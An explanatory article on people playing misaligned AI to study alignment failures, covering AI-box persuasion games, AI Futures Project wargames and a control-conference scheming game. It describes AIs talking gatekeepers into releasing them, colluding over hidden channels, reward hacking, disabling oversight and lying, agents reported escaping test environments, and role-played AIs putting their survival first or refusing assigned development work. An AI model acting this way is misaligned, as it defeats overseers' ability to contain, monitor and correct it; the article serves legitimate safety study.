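# Humans role-playing AI systems as a method for studying alignment failures

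## Why researchers have people play the part of an AI

Since 2002, people who study the risks of artificial intelligence have sometimes had a person play an AI system with aims its makers never intended. Other participants question the simulated AI, bargain with it, guard it or try to catch it misbehaving. Organisers hope to learn how an AI might deceive people, escape confinement or take power, and how officials, engineers and companies would behave in the meantime. The method is related to two older ones, military wargaming and a computer design technique in which a hidden operator pretends to be a program.

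In 2025 Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, joined eleven other people in a role-playing game about the next few years of AI development. One player was the US president, and another represented the whole field of AI safety. Adler played a rogue AI and rolled dice to determine its values. The resulting AI was not evil, but it would put its own survival ahead of the good of humanity if the two conflicted. Goldman (2025), in *Why this former OpenAI researcher thinks it’s time to start gaming out AI’s future*, reports that the game lasted five hours and that Adler's AI grew more capable with every half-hour round.

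### Alignment failure, scheming and human stand-ins

Adler's character was an example of an alignment failure, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. Scheming is a narrower case, in which the AI pursues such aims covertly and strategically while appearing to cooperate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes tests for something very similar, in which developers look for goal-directed behaviour that conflicts with their intentions, in a model that hides the conflict from its overseers. The report defines such capabilities by a system's observable outputs and their effects, without assuming anything about consciousness or experience. People can imitate outputs, so this kind of definition leaves room for human role-play. A player can type a false progress report, for example, and no one has to assume that the player's reasons resemble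 a machine's.

A human stand-in is a person who acts the part of an AI system in a study, whether or not the other participants know it. The term excludes experiments in which researchers instruct an AI model to play a misaligned AI. In 2024, according to Transformer's *What I learned roleplaying as a rogue AI*, researchers prompted two of Anthropic's Claude models to talk people into bad business decisions, and the models succeeded. The researchers chose the models' aim, much as the dice determined Adler's, but the models did the persuading, so the result is direct evidence of what they could do.

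Wargames in which language models play the human side or referee are the reverse arrangement, and they also fall outside the subject. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that such a game should not inform planning, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case, a documented argument that the use is safe. Matlin worries partly that the model's text determines both what an actor attempts and what then counts as having happened.

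### Why not test the real thing?

For most of the method's history, the systems researchers wanted to test did not exist yet. *Design by simulation* (1997), a guide for builders of spoken-dialogue systems, described a "vicious circle" in which designers must know how people talk to a machine before they can build one that talks back, but cannot learn this until such a machine exists. Researchers got around this by having a hidden person play the machine. *The Wizard of Oz* (Green and Wei-Haas, 1985) recounts how John Gould and colleagues at IBM studied a typewriter that took dictation, which was beyond the technology of the day, by seating a skilled typist in another room.

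Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, faced the same problem in 2002. He was arguing with people who thought a sealed computer with a single text channel could safely hold an AI smarter than any human. Neither side could produce such an AI, so Yudkowsky played it. Two decades later, scheming still posed this problem. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, described deceptive alignment as something researchers had so far anticipated only in theory. A deceptively aligned AI pretends during training to share its trainers' objective so that training will not change it.

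The models that did exist were too weak to play the part. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the deceptive outputs that researchers had drawn from recent models in the lab relatively simple. In some of those tests, models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism, then made false statements when confronted. A wargame requires much more, including plans that run for months against several governments. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, the game that Adler joined opens in a fictional April 2027, when a US company has just built a "superhuman coder" and China has stolen it. The project, a nonprofit forecasting group, had no such system to play the AI.

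Even with better models, safety is still a reason to have a person play the AI. To test whether a capable AI can talk its way out of confinement, an experimenter has to let it talk to someone with the power to release it, so a successful trial means the AI escapes. Running the same test with a person in the AI's role avoids that risk.

Events in the summer of 2026 changed which of these reasons matter most. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. OpenAI's agents had been communicating and collaborating before their July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Researchers therefore no longer need actors to find out whether an AI would ever break out of a test environment. Actors are still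 useful for imagining systems more capable than the current ones, and for trials too dangerous to run with a real AI.

Role-playing exercises also need few resources. Green and Wei-Haas thought it made little sense to develop special hardware and software for a one-off test when people, or "flexible liveware", were readily available. The AI Futures Project's exercise takes four hours and needs 8 to 14 people.

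### From hidden typists to rogue AIs

According to Green and Wei-Haas, researchers at Johns Hopkins University conceived the hidden-operator technique in 1975, and Gould's team first showed it publicly in 1981. The name "Wizard of Oz" first appeared in print in Jeff Kelley's 1983 thesis, and comes from the children's novel in which a man behind a curtain operates a terrifying apparition. In *Wizard of Oz (WoZ)*, Kelley recalls that early in that work the experimenter simulated the program's recognition of language "in toto". As the program improved, the hidden operator did less, until the software ran alone.

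In each of two tests, in March and July 2002, Yudkowsky played a confined AI in a private text chat and tried to persuade one other person to release it. He called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence" and left readers to decide whether that was better than none.

Larger games came later. Since 2019, a group of academics has been developing Intelligence Rising, in which players act as government leaders and company executives, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). Gruetzemacher and Avin (2024) draw lessons from 43 games played over four years. The AI Futures Project drew on more than a dozen tabletop exercises, discussion-based wargames in which participants play the main actors in a scenario, when it wrote *AI 2027*, its April 2025 forecast of very rapid AI progress. It has now run more than 30 in total. RAND's *Infinite Potential* is an after-action report on a similar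 series of exercises about the day after artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most intellectual work, arrives.

In 2026 the role-play reached a technical conference on AI control, the practice of assuming that models will misbehave and building safeguards to catch them. The conference took place on 18 and 19 April (*Berkeley ControlConf 2026*, 2026). In the evening, some attendees played a game called PartyArena. Transformer reports that every player was both a double-dealing AI agent with secret tasks and a monitor who scored points by reporting the others.

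### The designs

The designs differ mainly in whether participants know that a person is playing the AI and whether the organisers compare the outcome with anything.

| Design | What happens | Who knows that a person plays the AI | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-box experiment | One person plays a confined AI and tries, by text, to talk another (the gatekeeper) into releasing it | Both people | Usually none |
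| Wargame with an AI player | One participant in a tabletop exercise chooses the AI's actions; the rest play governments, companies and others | Everyone | Usually none |
| Policy exercise | Participants play officials or executives and respond to an AI that the organisers have written into the scenario | Everyone knows that the AI is fictional; no participant plays it | Usually none |
| Hidden-saboteur game or experiment | Some or all players carry out secret tasks while others try to catch them | Everyone knows the set-up; the tasks are secret | Varies |
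| Debate and consultancy | In debate, two experts argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do; in consultancy, a single expert, perhaps arguing for a false answer, advises the judge | Everyone; the judge does not know who is arguing for the false answer | Yes: debate against consultancy |
| Wizard-of-Oz study | A hidden person (the wizard) operates a machine that participants believe to be autonomous | Only the experimenters | Often, between versions of the machine or the task |

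People can behave differently when they know that a person is playing the AI. The gatekeeper in each of Yudkowsky's two tests knew that a person was typing, and that keeping the AI contained would earn $10 in one test and $20 in the other. Players in a wargame about rogue AI can guess what worries the organisers. Psychologists use the term "demand characteristics" for cues from which participants can infer what researchers expect, and which therefore shape their behaviour. Hiding the human operator removes some of these cues but requires deceiving the participants.

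A comparison group helps to identify causes. One early wizard study at Johns Hopkins compared typed requests with spoken ones, so the experimenters could trace differences in people's behaviour to how they entered their requests. The AI Futures Project describes its results loosely. Sometimes the AI follows human intentions, sometimes it is misaligned, and "in a few cases" the game ends in a third world war. The project's page gives no tally, and even a tally would not show whether a war came from the AI's aims, that evening's mix of players, or a ruling by the facilitator, who runs the exercise and decides what each action achieves.

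### What a stand-in can be evidence of

A session in which a person plays the AI may support a conclusion about how people respond to an AI, what an AI could do, or what it would choose to do. The same session can be decent evidence for one of these conclusions and nearly worthless for another.

Conclusions about how people respond to an AI depend on participants treating the human stand-in roughly as they would treat the machine. Researchers can partly check this by asking participants afterwards what they believed, or by repeating the session with a real system once one exists. Some human weaknesses probably carry over to work with real systems even if the illusion is weak. At PartyArena, Transformer's reporter watched the monitors grow sleepy and lose interest, and the best schemers won by outlasting them. Engineers who spend their days reviewing AI logs may tire similarly.

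Role-play can also test which moves are available to an AI. A player who gets around a safeguard shows that it can be done, whether or not an AI would do it. If the player fails, that is much weaker evidence, because a more capable system might see a way that the player missed. Even a success counts only to the extent that the game's rules resemble the real world, and in a wargame someone at the table usually decides whether a move works.

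*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* recounts a game in which the players responded to a rogue AI by unplugging servers around the world, and still lost. By the time they had done this, a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The players largely agreed that it would find some way to expand its power, perhaps through "something we'd never even think of", but nobody had to work out what that way was. The defeat reflects what a group of AI thinkers and former officials believed about superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. A group of sceptics might well have scored the same position as a win. Matlin's complaint about language models, that the same source decides both what is attempted and whether it works, applies to these human players too.

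Conclusions about what an AI would choose to do need the strongest assumptions. The real system would have to have the aims given to the player and pursue them as a person would. According to *Design by simulation*, a simulation can be useful only if designers can specify in detail beforehand how the future system will behave. The designer of a calendar program can at least try to do this, but how a rogue AI will behave is what the researchers are trying to find out.

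Goldman reports that Adler came away from his game struck by the thought that the biggest power struggle might be among AIs rather than between AIs and humans. By then, the organisers had surprised the table with a second player, who acted as a rogue AI in the hands of the Chinese government. The game also drew Adler's attention to a move available to AIs. Agents that can message one another may be able to collude, so people should watch the channels between them. The game gave a small hint about human responses too, since other characters went to the AI for advice on superintelligence.

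The episode is very weak evidence that real AIs will fight each other for power. Dice determined how much the AI valued its own survival, the organisers chose to include a rival, and the AI's rate of improvement came from the *AI 2027* forecast. The rest was Adler's judgment of how something with those aims would act. He wrote, "I'm not actually a superintelligence," and thought his plans were probably all worse than a real one's. Better plans would not have made the evidence stronger, though, because a different roll at the start would have given him a different AI to play.

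## AI-box experiments: can a person talk their way out of confinement?

Yudkowsky ran his two tests in 2002 to settle one argument, a narrower purpose than that of the game Adler joined. He set out the argument as a dialogue in *AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky, 2002), a post to a mailing list. One speaker proposes to keep an AI sealed off until its programmers are convinced it is safe. The other replies that an AI smarter than any human would convince them to open the box. The first speaker cannot see how, because a person can always say no, so the second offers a bet. They will talk for at least two hours, with the second speaker as the AI. If the AI is still in the box at the end, the first speaker collects $10.

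A win for the person playing the AI would be informative because that person is not a superintelligence. If an ordinary human can persuade a determined gatekeeper to release them in an evening, then the gatekeeper's failure to imagine a persuasive argument is not good evidence that none exists. A more persuasive AI should succeed more easily. A loss, like any failure by a human stand-in, would show much less. Yudkowsky did not mind if the game was unfair, and wrote that if one side turned out to have no chance, that was a legitimate answer to the question.

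### The rules and whom they favour

For the first games, Yudkowsky and his gatekeepers agreed only on secrecy and the two-hour minimum. He wrote the full protocol after the second game. He said he had already followed its restrictions on the AI player, and that he wished he had thought of the restrictions on the gatekeeper sooner.

The rules favor the gatekeeper, who may resist with logic or illogic, refuse outright, or drop out of character. The AI can promise the gatekeeper anything within the game, but the stand-in may not use real-world inducements, such as offering $100 after the game or sending someone to make threats. The only money involved is the sum that the stand-in pays if the AI stays in, which gives the gatekeeper a small reason to hold out. The gatekeeper also settles any dispute about the rules, and the AI wins only if the gatekeeper personally announces its release. Yudkowsky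 cited this last rule when a member of the mailing list objected that the stand-in could simply cheat.

The release must also be voluntary, so tricking the gatekeeper into typing "You are out" does not count. Under this rule, a gatekeeper can win a game in which a real AI would clearly have escaped. *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* describes a game that a person playing the AI lost to an anonymous gatekeeper who found it uninteresting. The AI was still officially in its box at the end, although it had acquired the medical databases of 500 American hospitals, round-the-clock video from people's phones, and a cloud of nanobots in the atmosphere.

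The rules that help the person playing the AI mostly stop the gatekeeper from walking away. The gatekeeper must keep talking for the agreed time and cannot threaten to destroy the hardware the moment the AI asks for its freedom. The AI cannot lose before the time is up, and the game continues for as long as the gatekeeper is willing to listen. The extra time mattered when Yudkowsky played his second gatekeeper, David McFadzean. He told the cryptographer Hal Finney that he had won after about four hours, not two.

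The stand-in also controls the facts of the scenario. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI can provide one, and both players must assume that it works. If the gatekeeper wants a week to think, the stand-in can announce that a week has passed. When the gatekeeper inspects the AI's source code, the stand-in supplies the results, on the reasoning that a sufficiently advanced AI could rewrite its code or disguise its thoughts. The gatekeeper can disregard all of this, but cannot go away and check the AI's claims, which would be the most natural defence in real life.

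The gatekeeper also decides alone, with both the power and the right to free the AI and no committee or friends to consult. This helps the person playing the AI a great deal. Yudkowsky listed variants in which several gatekeepers must agree, but said he did not have time to try them.

The last important rule is that neither player may reveal anything except the outcome unless both consent. Secrecy protects both players from embarrassment, but it probably helps the player standing in for the AI more. The protocol frees that player from the ethics of ordinary persuasion, and they may want to use material that neither player would want made public.

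### Fourteen games

Yudkowsky won both 2002 games. People then began offering him thousands of dollars if he could beat them. By 2008 he had accepted three of these challenges, after checking that the challengers could afford to lose the money. He won the first, lost the next two and stopped, because he disliked the person he turned into when he started losing. He has disclosed little about his method except that it involved no clever trick.

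In 2013 Tuxedage, a pseudonymous member of the rationality and AI forum LessWrong, reported in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* that he had won one game as gatekeeper and one as the AI, after an earlier loss. He had tightened Yudkowsky's rules in the AI's favour, so that gatekeepers could not browse the web during the game or answer every message with "k". He planned his arguments in advance, set a fast pace to leave the gatekeeper no time to think, and considered emotional trickery central to the game. SoundLogic, the gatekeeper he beat, had signed up out of curiosity about what kind of argument could work.

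Tuxedage then raised his price and lost twice. His first opponent, Alexei, had called the AI victories "weak sauce" and said it was not hard to say no. Before the game, Alexei negotiated one rule change that let the gatekeeper, rather than the AI, decide what was true in the game's world. If the AI argued that people were dying every day it stayed confined, Alexei could reply that nobody died in this world. He held out for two and a half hours, though Tuxedage records that Alexei became convinced he would have lost under the original rule. The second, anonymous opponent had studied Tuxedage's published advice, worked out how heavily he relied on a script, and misled him for half the game. That game lasted five hours and ran to 17,000 words.

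Most of the winning conversations remain secret. *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (pinkgothic, 2015) includes one, published with the gatekeeper's consent. pinkgothic, a keen text role-player who expected to lose, drafted some arguments the day before and played from inside a closet to get into the part of a friendly AI that wanted to help mankind. The gatekeeper put the AI's chances of winning at 0% and spent two of the two and a half hours firing off questions to stop it from making its case. pinkgothic thinks the questions backfired because they drew the gatekeeper so far into his role that he found it hard to step out of character. Part of the log is missing, and the two players reconstructed that part from memory.

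The most recent account, *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* (Datawitch, 2024), describes a game against a housemate called Ra. Datawitch had thought it impossible to lose to someone of roughly equal ability. The two typed to each other from separate rooms for about four hours, after which Datawitch let the AI out and put their head down on the desk, exhausted.

| When | Playing the AI | Gatekeeper | Money at stake | Result |
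|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2002 | Yudkowsky | Nathan Russell | $10 to the gatekeeper for holding out | Released |
| July 2002 | Yudkowsky | David McFadzean | $20 to the gatekeeper for holding out | Released |
| By 2008 | Yudkowsky | Three challengers | Thousands of dollars | One release, two losses |
| January 2013 | Tuxedage | LessWrong member | Not known | Not released |
| September 2013 | Fjoelsvider | Tuxedage | Not known | Not released |
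| September 2013 | Tuxedage | SoundLogic | $20 to play, $40 more for a release | Released |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | Alexei | $300 to play, $450 more for a release | Not released |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | Anonymous | $300 to play, $450 more for a release | Not released |
| By December 2013 | Tuxedage | Anonymous | Not known | Released |
| 2015 | pinkgothic | A friend | None | Released |
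| 2024 | Ra | Datawitch | None | Released |
| Undated | Anonymous | Anonymous | Not known | Not released |

That makes seven releases in fourteen games.

### What one release proves, and what five games measure

If someone claims that no human could talk them into opening the box, losing one game disproves the claim. The loss also weakens the reasoning behind it, which other people share. Alexei won his game and still concluded that being unable to think of a persuasive argument is "a terrible method of estimating how likely I am to be persuaded."

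How often gatekeepers give in is a different matter, and a handful of games says very little about it. Take Yudkowsky's three releases in five games, and assume for the moment that every game had the same unknown chance *p* of ending in a release and that no game influenced another. A 95% interval contains the values of *p* that fit this result tolerably well. At its lower end, the chance of getting three or more releases in five games has dropped to 2.5%:

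10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵ = 0.025

The solution, about 0.15, is the lower end of the interval. At the upper end, *p* is about 0.95, where the chance of three or fewer releases is 2.5%. The results are therefore consistent with gatekeepers releasing the AI anywhere from about one time in seven to nearly every time. Tuxedage's two releases in five games as the AI give an interval from about 5% to 85%. Pooling all fourteen games narrows it to between 23% and 77%, but this treats Yudkowsky playing for thousands of dollars and two housemates playing for nothing as repetitions of the same experiment.

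Defenders of the game answer that how often the AI wins hardly matters. If an AI has even a 1% chance of talking its way out, no combination of locks and alarms that the gatekeeper can switch off will make the box more than 99% secure. This is right for a box with one gatekeeper but less clear for a box with several. If each of three gatekeepers gave in 15% of the time, independently of the others, all three would do so in about one game in 300. The independence is doubtful, though. One reader of Tuxedage's account noted that an AI could play gatekeepers against each other by warning each that another was about to give in.

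A gatekeeper can release the AI without a lasting change of mind, and a temporary one would be enough for a real AI to escape. When asked some time after the game whether the decision had been right, SoundLogic said no and described having gone through a phase of wanting to let the AI out. One person who released Yudkowsky remained an advocate of boxing.

The players' forecasts suggest that people judge these contests badly. pinkgothic's gatekeeper put the chance of losing at 0% and lost. Alexei said 2% and his anonymous successor said less than 1%. Both won, but both reported that they had come close to giving in. Tuxedage, who played the AI in those two games, had put his chances of winning at 90% and 85%. If those estimates had been accurate, he would have had only a 1.5% chance of losing both.

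The anonymous gatekeeper also changed a forecast about real AI, even though they had just won the game. Before playing, they gave an AI confined to answering questions a 50% chance of winning against them. Afterwards, they raised it to more than 80%. As an explanation, Tuxedage suggested that people who have paid hundreds of dollars for an experience have a motive to find it impressive.

### Secret transcripts and missing games

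Yudkowsky explained the secrecy in July 2002, when a member of the mailing list asked to see the conversations. He did not want everyone to read the transcript and say that *that* would not have convinced them. He thought advocates of boxing would find it harder to convince themselves that it could not happen to them if they did not know what had happened to the gatekeeper. He also joked that he did not want anyone else to know "the human root password."

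The reasoning behind the secrecy is sound up to a point, because an argument that works on one person may look feeble to another, who would have faced a different one. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking anything. In *The AI Box Experiment*, a thread that Byzantine Laser started on a role-playing game's forum, one scientist asked why anybody should believe the games had taken place. A player called Arenamontanus, who knew some of the people involved, vouched for their sincerity but agreed that someone ought to do the experiment properly and publish it. As things stood, academics could cite it only as an anecdote.

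It is more plausible that some gatekeepers gave in for reasons that would not apply to a real AI than that Yudkowsky faked his wins. He later lost two games for large sums and said so, which would be odd if he had faked the earlier results. A gatekeeper who worries about AI risk might decide that a reported escape would be good publicity for the cause. The protocol rules out real-world considerations, so the person playing the AI should not make that argument, but the gatekeeper could still think of it unprompted. Only the transcript could show whether the conversation had drifted that way, though it might not settle the question.

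pinkgothic's publication was a small test of Yudkowsky's fear, and he turned out to be half right. The first reader to comment wrote, just as he had predicted, "I would never do what the Gatekeeper did here." The same reader nevertheless found the log very convincing about what other people would do, and concluded that an AI need not be superintelligent to get out. It would only have to persuade someone that it was sentient and not obviously evil. A second reader said that releasing logs did far more to make an escape seem plausible than refusing to. A third still did not believe the result, but accepted that it seemed to be a real one. On this evidence, publication costs less than Yudkowsky expected, although three people commenting on a forum are a small sample.

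A better argument for secrecy is that publication would change the game. Datawitch said a lot in the conversation with Ra that was not for posting, and thought the game would have gone differently without the expectation of privacy. A reader added that gatekeepers whose words will appear online have a strong incentive not to become known as someone who was fooled into letting the AI out. Having a third party read the log in confidence avoids some of this problem. Alexei did so for Tuxedage's anonymous game and confirmed that it had happened and that nobody had broken the rules. One of Datawitch's readers suggested that the third party also answer a couple of specific questions, such as whether the stand-in had bribed the gatekeeper, or whether the gatekeeper had given in to spread the word about AI safety. That seems to me the obvious compromise, and it would take almost no effort.

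Unreported games are a harder problem than missing transcripts, because a gatekeeper who says no for two hours has nothing interesting to report. In the comments on Datawitch's post, at least two readers said they had once won as gatekeeper, one of them "with ease", and one wondered how many other people had never reported a win. Tuxedage, who followed these games closely, wrote in 2013 that he knew of only two people who had won as the AI, out of "many many" attempts, and advised gatekeepers that they should win by default.

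A small number of unreported games can greatly change the estimated release rate. If a record showed three releases in five games but omitted fifteen gatekeeper wins, the true rate would be three in twenty, with an interval from about 3% to 38%. Yudkowsky recommended that players announce each game and the sum at stake on a public forum beforehand, which would have prevented this problem. Few players seem to have done so consistently, and Datawitch and Ra did not. Yudkowsky described the two games he had just won as "strictly anecdotal evidence", a description that fits the larger collection of games at least as well.

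### Volunteers playing for small change

The people who played these games were not a representative sample. In 2002, Yudkowsky's policy was to play only against people who advocated boxing and said they could not imagine being persuaded. Those were the people he wanted to refute, but we can learn little from their games about how a trained guard would behave. Tuxedage played against the highest bidders. Datawitch already believed that a real superintelligence could escape, so losing refuted only a belief about human opponents. One of Tuxedage's readers suspected that the forum's members lose because they are unusually willing to take arguments seriously, a weakness that is "thankfully" less common in the general population. That may be true, but AI laboratories recruit from much the same circles, so their staff may share the weakness.

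Finney raised a more basic doubt, asking what the 2002 gatekeepers had thought would happen if they changed their minds, and why they wanted to keep the AI in at all. He proposed that third parties question each gatekeeper in public before the game, so that everyone could see how committed the gatekeeper was. Yudkowsky liked the idea and added it to his page.

The size of the stakes is the nearest thing to evidence on this point. Yudkowsky won both games played for $10 or $20, but only one of the three played for thousands. The gatekeeper who lost that high-stakes game later said that he had intended to ignore the stakes because he wanted to see the method, and that he doubted Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real reason to win. However, this pattern could easily arise by chance. If stakes made no difference and three of the five games were going to end in release, both low-stakes games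 would be among those three 30% of the time. The games also differed in more than their stakes, since by Yudkowsky's account the high-stakes challengers were curious and did not seem sincerely convinced that even a superhuman AI could not persuade them.

Higher stakes also may not make the game more realistic. A guard who believed that the AI was friendly and could cure diseases would have strong reasons to release it. In the game those benefits are imaginary, but the $5,000 is real, so a large bet gives the gatekeeper a reason to refuse that a real guard would not have. Playing for no money avoids this, but only works if the gatekeeper can take an imaginary catastrophe seriously. Datawitch replied to the sceptics that the game is easier than the real job in other respects, because a gatekeeper has to last two hours against a person, while a real guard would face something much cleverer in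 eight-hour shifts.

Another objection, from *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment*, is that nobody would expect Yudkowsky to talk his way past an actual prison guard in a few hours, even though he can pretend to be an AI and win his freedom about half the time. Plenty of prisoners would like to talk their way out, and very few manage it. I find this the most persuasive of the sceptical arguments, but it mainly draws attention to the experiment's rule that a single gatekeeper decides alone. Arenamontanus, who had heard the same objection from a colleague, attributed the difference to the system around the guard. Prisons punish disloyal staff and check their decisions, and a guard on the cell block still has to get the prisoner past someone at the front door. Another member of the forum pointed out that psychologists talk to prisoners all the time but aren't given the keys.

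Designers of a real box could copy this by ensuring that whoever talks to the AI cannot release it. They could also restrict the AI's inputs and outputs or periodically reset its memory, both of which are among the proposals listed on the Alignment Forum wiki page *AI Boxing (Containment)*. Hourly resets would ruin most of the strategies Tuxedage describes, which depend on building up immersion. The fourteen games used none of these measures, so they are evidence only against a rather careless kind of box.

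### Does anyone still use a box?

By 2024 the proposal that Yudkowsky had set out to refute looked outdated. Datawitch observed that OpenAI and Google had given their models internet access within a few months of launching them. One reader thought the game's premise a little silly in retrospect, since a company that builds a dangerous AI will connect it to everybody's email and calendars to pay for the research. If so, it doesn't matter whether a gatekeeper could resist persuasion, because nobody will have been assigned to keep the AI confined.

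Another reader replied that the gatekeeper's job still exists under a different name. Before a laboratory gives a model access to the wider world, someone reads its output and decides whether to approve it, and these reviewers probably consider themselves hard to fool. Laboratories also still try to isolate models during internal testing, and the agents that broke out in the summer of 2026 came from such environments. Overconfidence could do harm in either setting, and the games are a fair warning against it, but they are a poor guide to how often reviewers would give way. Researchers can now measure a real model's persuasiveness directly. Reviewers can also consult colleagues and run independent tests, which Yudkowsky's protocol does not allow the gatekeeper to do.

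## Wargames in which a player acts as the AI

The AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise involves more roles than Yudkowsky's protocol, in which a single gatekeeper talks alone with the AI. Players act as presidents, company executives and safety researchers, the people a gatekeeper would normally answer to. The AI player can advise, mislead or bargain with any of them over many months of game time.

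Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the project, is a former OpenAI governance researcher. *The Treacherous Turn is finished! (AI-takeover-themed tabletop RPG)* (Kokotajlo, 2023) announced an earlier game in which all the players together act as a misaligned AI and a game master controls the humans who oppose it. In the project's exercise, most players take human roles, so it can also provide some evidence about how officials and executives respond.

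### How a game runs

Each player represents a person or group with some influence over how AI develops. Roles have included the president, the heads of AI companies, the Chinese government, Europe, "NATO and US Allies", and the entire AI safety field (as one role). The organisers want players to draw on their work experience. The AI Futures Project says past participants include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as congressional staff and journalists.

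The AI player begins by rolling dice for the AI's goals, which can include aligned ones, misaligned ones and combinations. The other players may not know the result. Adler explains in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* that the project's team uses dice because they believe, as he does, that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as people want, so whether the first powerful ones share human values may be a matter of luck. In one game, the AI's goal was to follow its developer's written specification, but it was also prone to short-sighted reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended).

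Play then proceeds in rounds of about 30 minutes, each representing a few months. The players decide what their characters will attempt, and the facilitator rules on what happens. The AI's capabilities, including its ability to train stronger AIs, grow each round at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*. Dice also settle some contests between humans. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter about AI, joined one of two games at a conference called The Curve in November 2024. In *AI 92 behind the curve*, he recalls that he started as Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, lost a power struggle over a merged national AI project on a die roll, and played Elon Musk from then on.

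Most games end with somebody building superintelligence. Cyberattacks have always happened by then, and sometimes an invasion of Taiwan has too. In some games, governments pay so little attention that the leading company ends up with the power. Games can run past the advertised four hours, and one player remembers a game that took more than six. Enthusiasts have also made their own versions. In *AI Endgame Simulation Game (ai-2027 Tabletop Exercise)*, Parzival invited people in Munich to play one in which each ten-minute turn represents a month.

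The AI Futures Project has run more than 30 games but has published no tally of how they ended, and none of its blog posts from June 2025 to January 2026 is a report on the games. Other organisers have shared more. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) looks for recurring patterns in the games of Intelligence Rising. The rules of the AI Futures Project's exercise are also hard to find. When the project advertised for a developer in *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, one volunteer said the public summary had "precious little mechanical information" and asked whether a write-up existed. Outsiders have to rely on a handful of stories from players, who probably write up the games that surprised them and skip the dull ones.

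### Who won, and what decided it

The game Mowshowitz joined ended well. He attributes this to the first dice roll, which gave the AIs goals close to "true morality". He believes the same game would have ended badly with misaligned AIs, which he thinks are far more likely in such a situation. The humans agreed on a pause near the end, but it was too loose to work, and he presumes that misaligned AIs would have prevented a stricter one.

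The humans' choices before the ending depended much less on the dice. Mowshowitz, playing Altman, gave his alignment team roughly what it insisted on. When OpenAI took its worries to the president, the player in that role was busy with geopolitics and never responded. Everyone ended up delegating decisions to the AIs, because anyone who held back would lose to somebody who didn't. The AIs needed only to seem helpful and aligned. The players handed over control without knowing the AIs' goals, so they would presumably have done the same for AIs with worse goals. A game among humans is a reasonable way to study how competition leads people to delegate, although players with an afternoon to win may delegate more freely than a real government would.

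Adler's suspicion that the biggest power struggle might be among AIs depends heavily on his roll, which put the AI's own survival first. An AI that cares most about surviving has reason to fear a competitor, whereas two AIs with the goals from Mowshowitz's game would have had little to fight about. Adler's advice to watch the channels between AIs depends less on the roll, since AIs with many different goals could gain from coordinating secretly.

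In another pair of games, the organisers changed the assumptions about how the humans would act. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a written scenario in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Subtitled *Plan A*, it is a recommendation, whereas *AI 2027* was a forecast. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that it is "deliberately a bit optimistic" about the government's choices. One player has described a game with a similar premise, in which the US executive was more competent and more worried about AI than the player expected the real one to be. The executive led an international agreement to pause for as long as possible, and the humans won easily.

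In the same player's second game, "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the worried and competent one. It considered both human extinction and American dominance of AI unacceptable. The companies, Europe and the safety community behaved roughly as the players expected them to in reality, and this time the AIs won easily.

The player attributes the results to bargaining power. If the US proposes a pause and China refuses, the US can return to a race that it will probably win, at some risk of an AI takeover. China therefore does well to accept almost any deal that gives it a share of the future. In the first game China tried a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil would not back it for fear of opposing the US. When China proposes the pause, it has less computing power and international influence than the US, and nothing comparable to threaten or offer. Readers can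 assess this argument without playing, and it is more informative than the two results, which came from one game of each kind, with the AI's goals drawn separately for each.

In "Optimal China", the AI wanted power but kept within certain ethical limits. American laboratories tested it but missed its desire for power because they mainly looked for egregious acts, which this AI would not have committed. The player knew of no good real-world tests for power-seeking or persuasion. Such tests need realistic environments, which are difficult to build. Laboratories could work on this gap even if they doubt the game's ending.

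A smaller episode shows how acting out a scenario can make a detail important. The AI's goals included following its specification, so the group used OpenAI's published one as a reference. The AI's first priority was principles such as human rights, and its second was obeying the system prompt, an operator's standing instructions to a model. When a power struggle broke out inside an American laboratory, the outcome came to depend on who physically controlled the computers and could write that prompt.

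### AIs that would not build their successors

*AI 2027* depends on AIs speeding up the development of stronger AIs, and the exercise uses the scenario's pace of progress. Some AI players have refused to contribute to this speedup. In one game, all the AIs were misaligned, and they declined to improve themselves rapidly because they did not think they could control the resulting superintelligences.

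In a second game, the American AI was aligned with its specification, which included human flourishing, but it did not trust the Trump administration, which had taken over its company. It refused to work on new capabilities until people it trusted were in charge, though it was still willing to sabotage China's progress. A participant later called this game unrealistic because it had started from an optimistic mix of values.

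People who heard these stories disagreed about whether a real AI would refuse. One objection was that AIs would face the same pressure as companies, because an AI that held back could expect a competitor's AI to go ahead. Developers would also tend to select AIs that believed whatever kept them productive, including that their alignment methods would probably work on the next model. The reply was that humans race partly because they are unsure how dangerous superintelligence is, and that a smarter AI would be less unsure. Another reader thought refusal made sense only if alignment was close to impossible. If it was merely too hard for people, an AI slightly smarter than them might solve it and then build its successor without fear.

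The games cannot settle this argument, but they show that refusal would make sense for an AI under several different sets of goals, which a forecaster could overlook when drawing a smooth curve of improving capabilities. However, the people who volunteer to play a rogue AI have often spent years worrying that humans will lose control of superintelligence, and they probably bring that worry to the part. It might never come up in the reasoning of a model trained mainly to finish research tasks.

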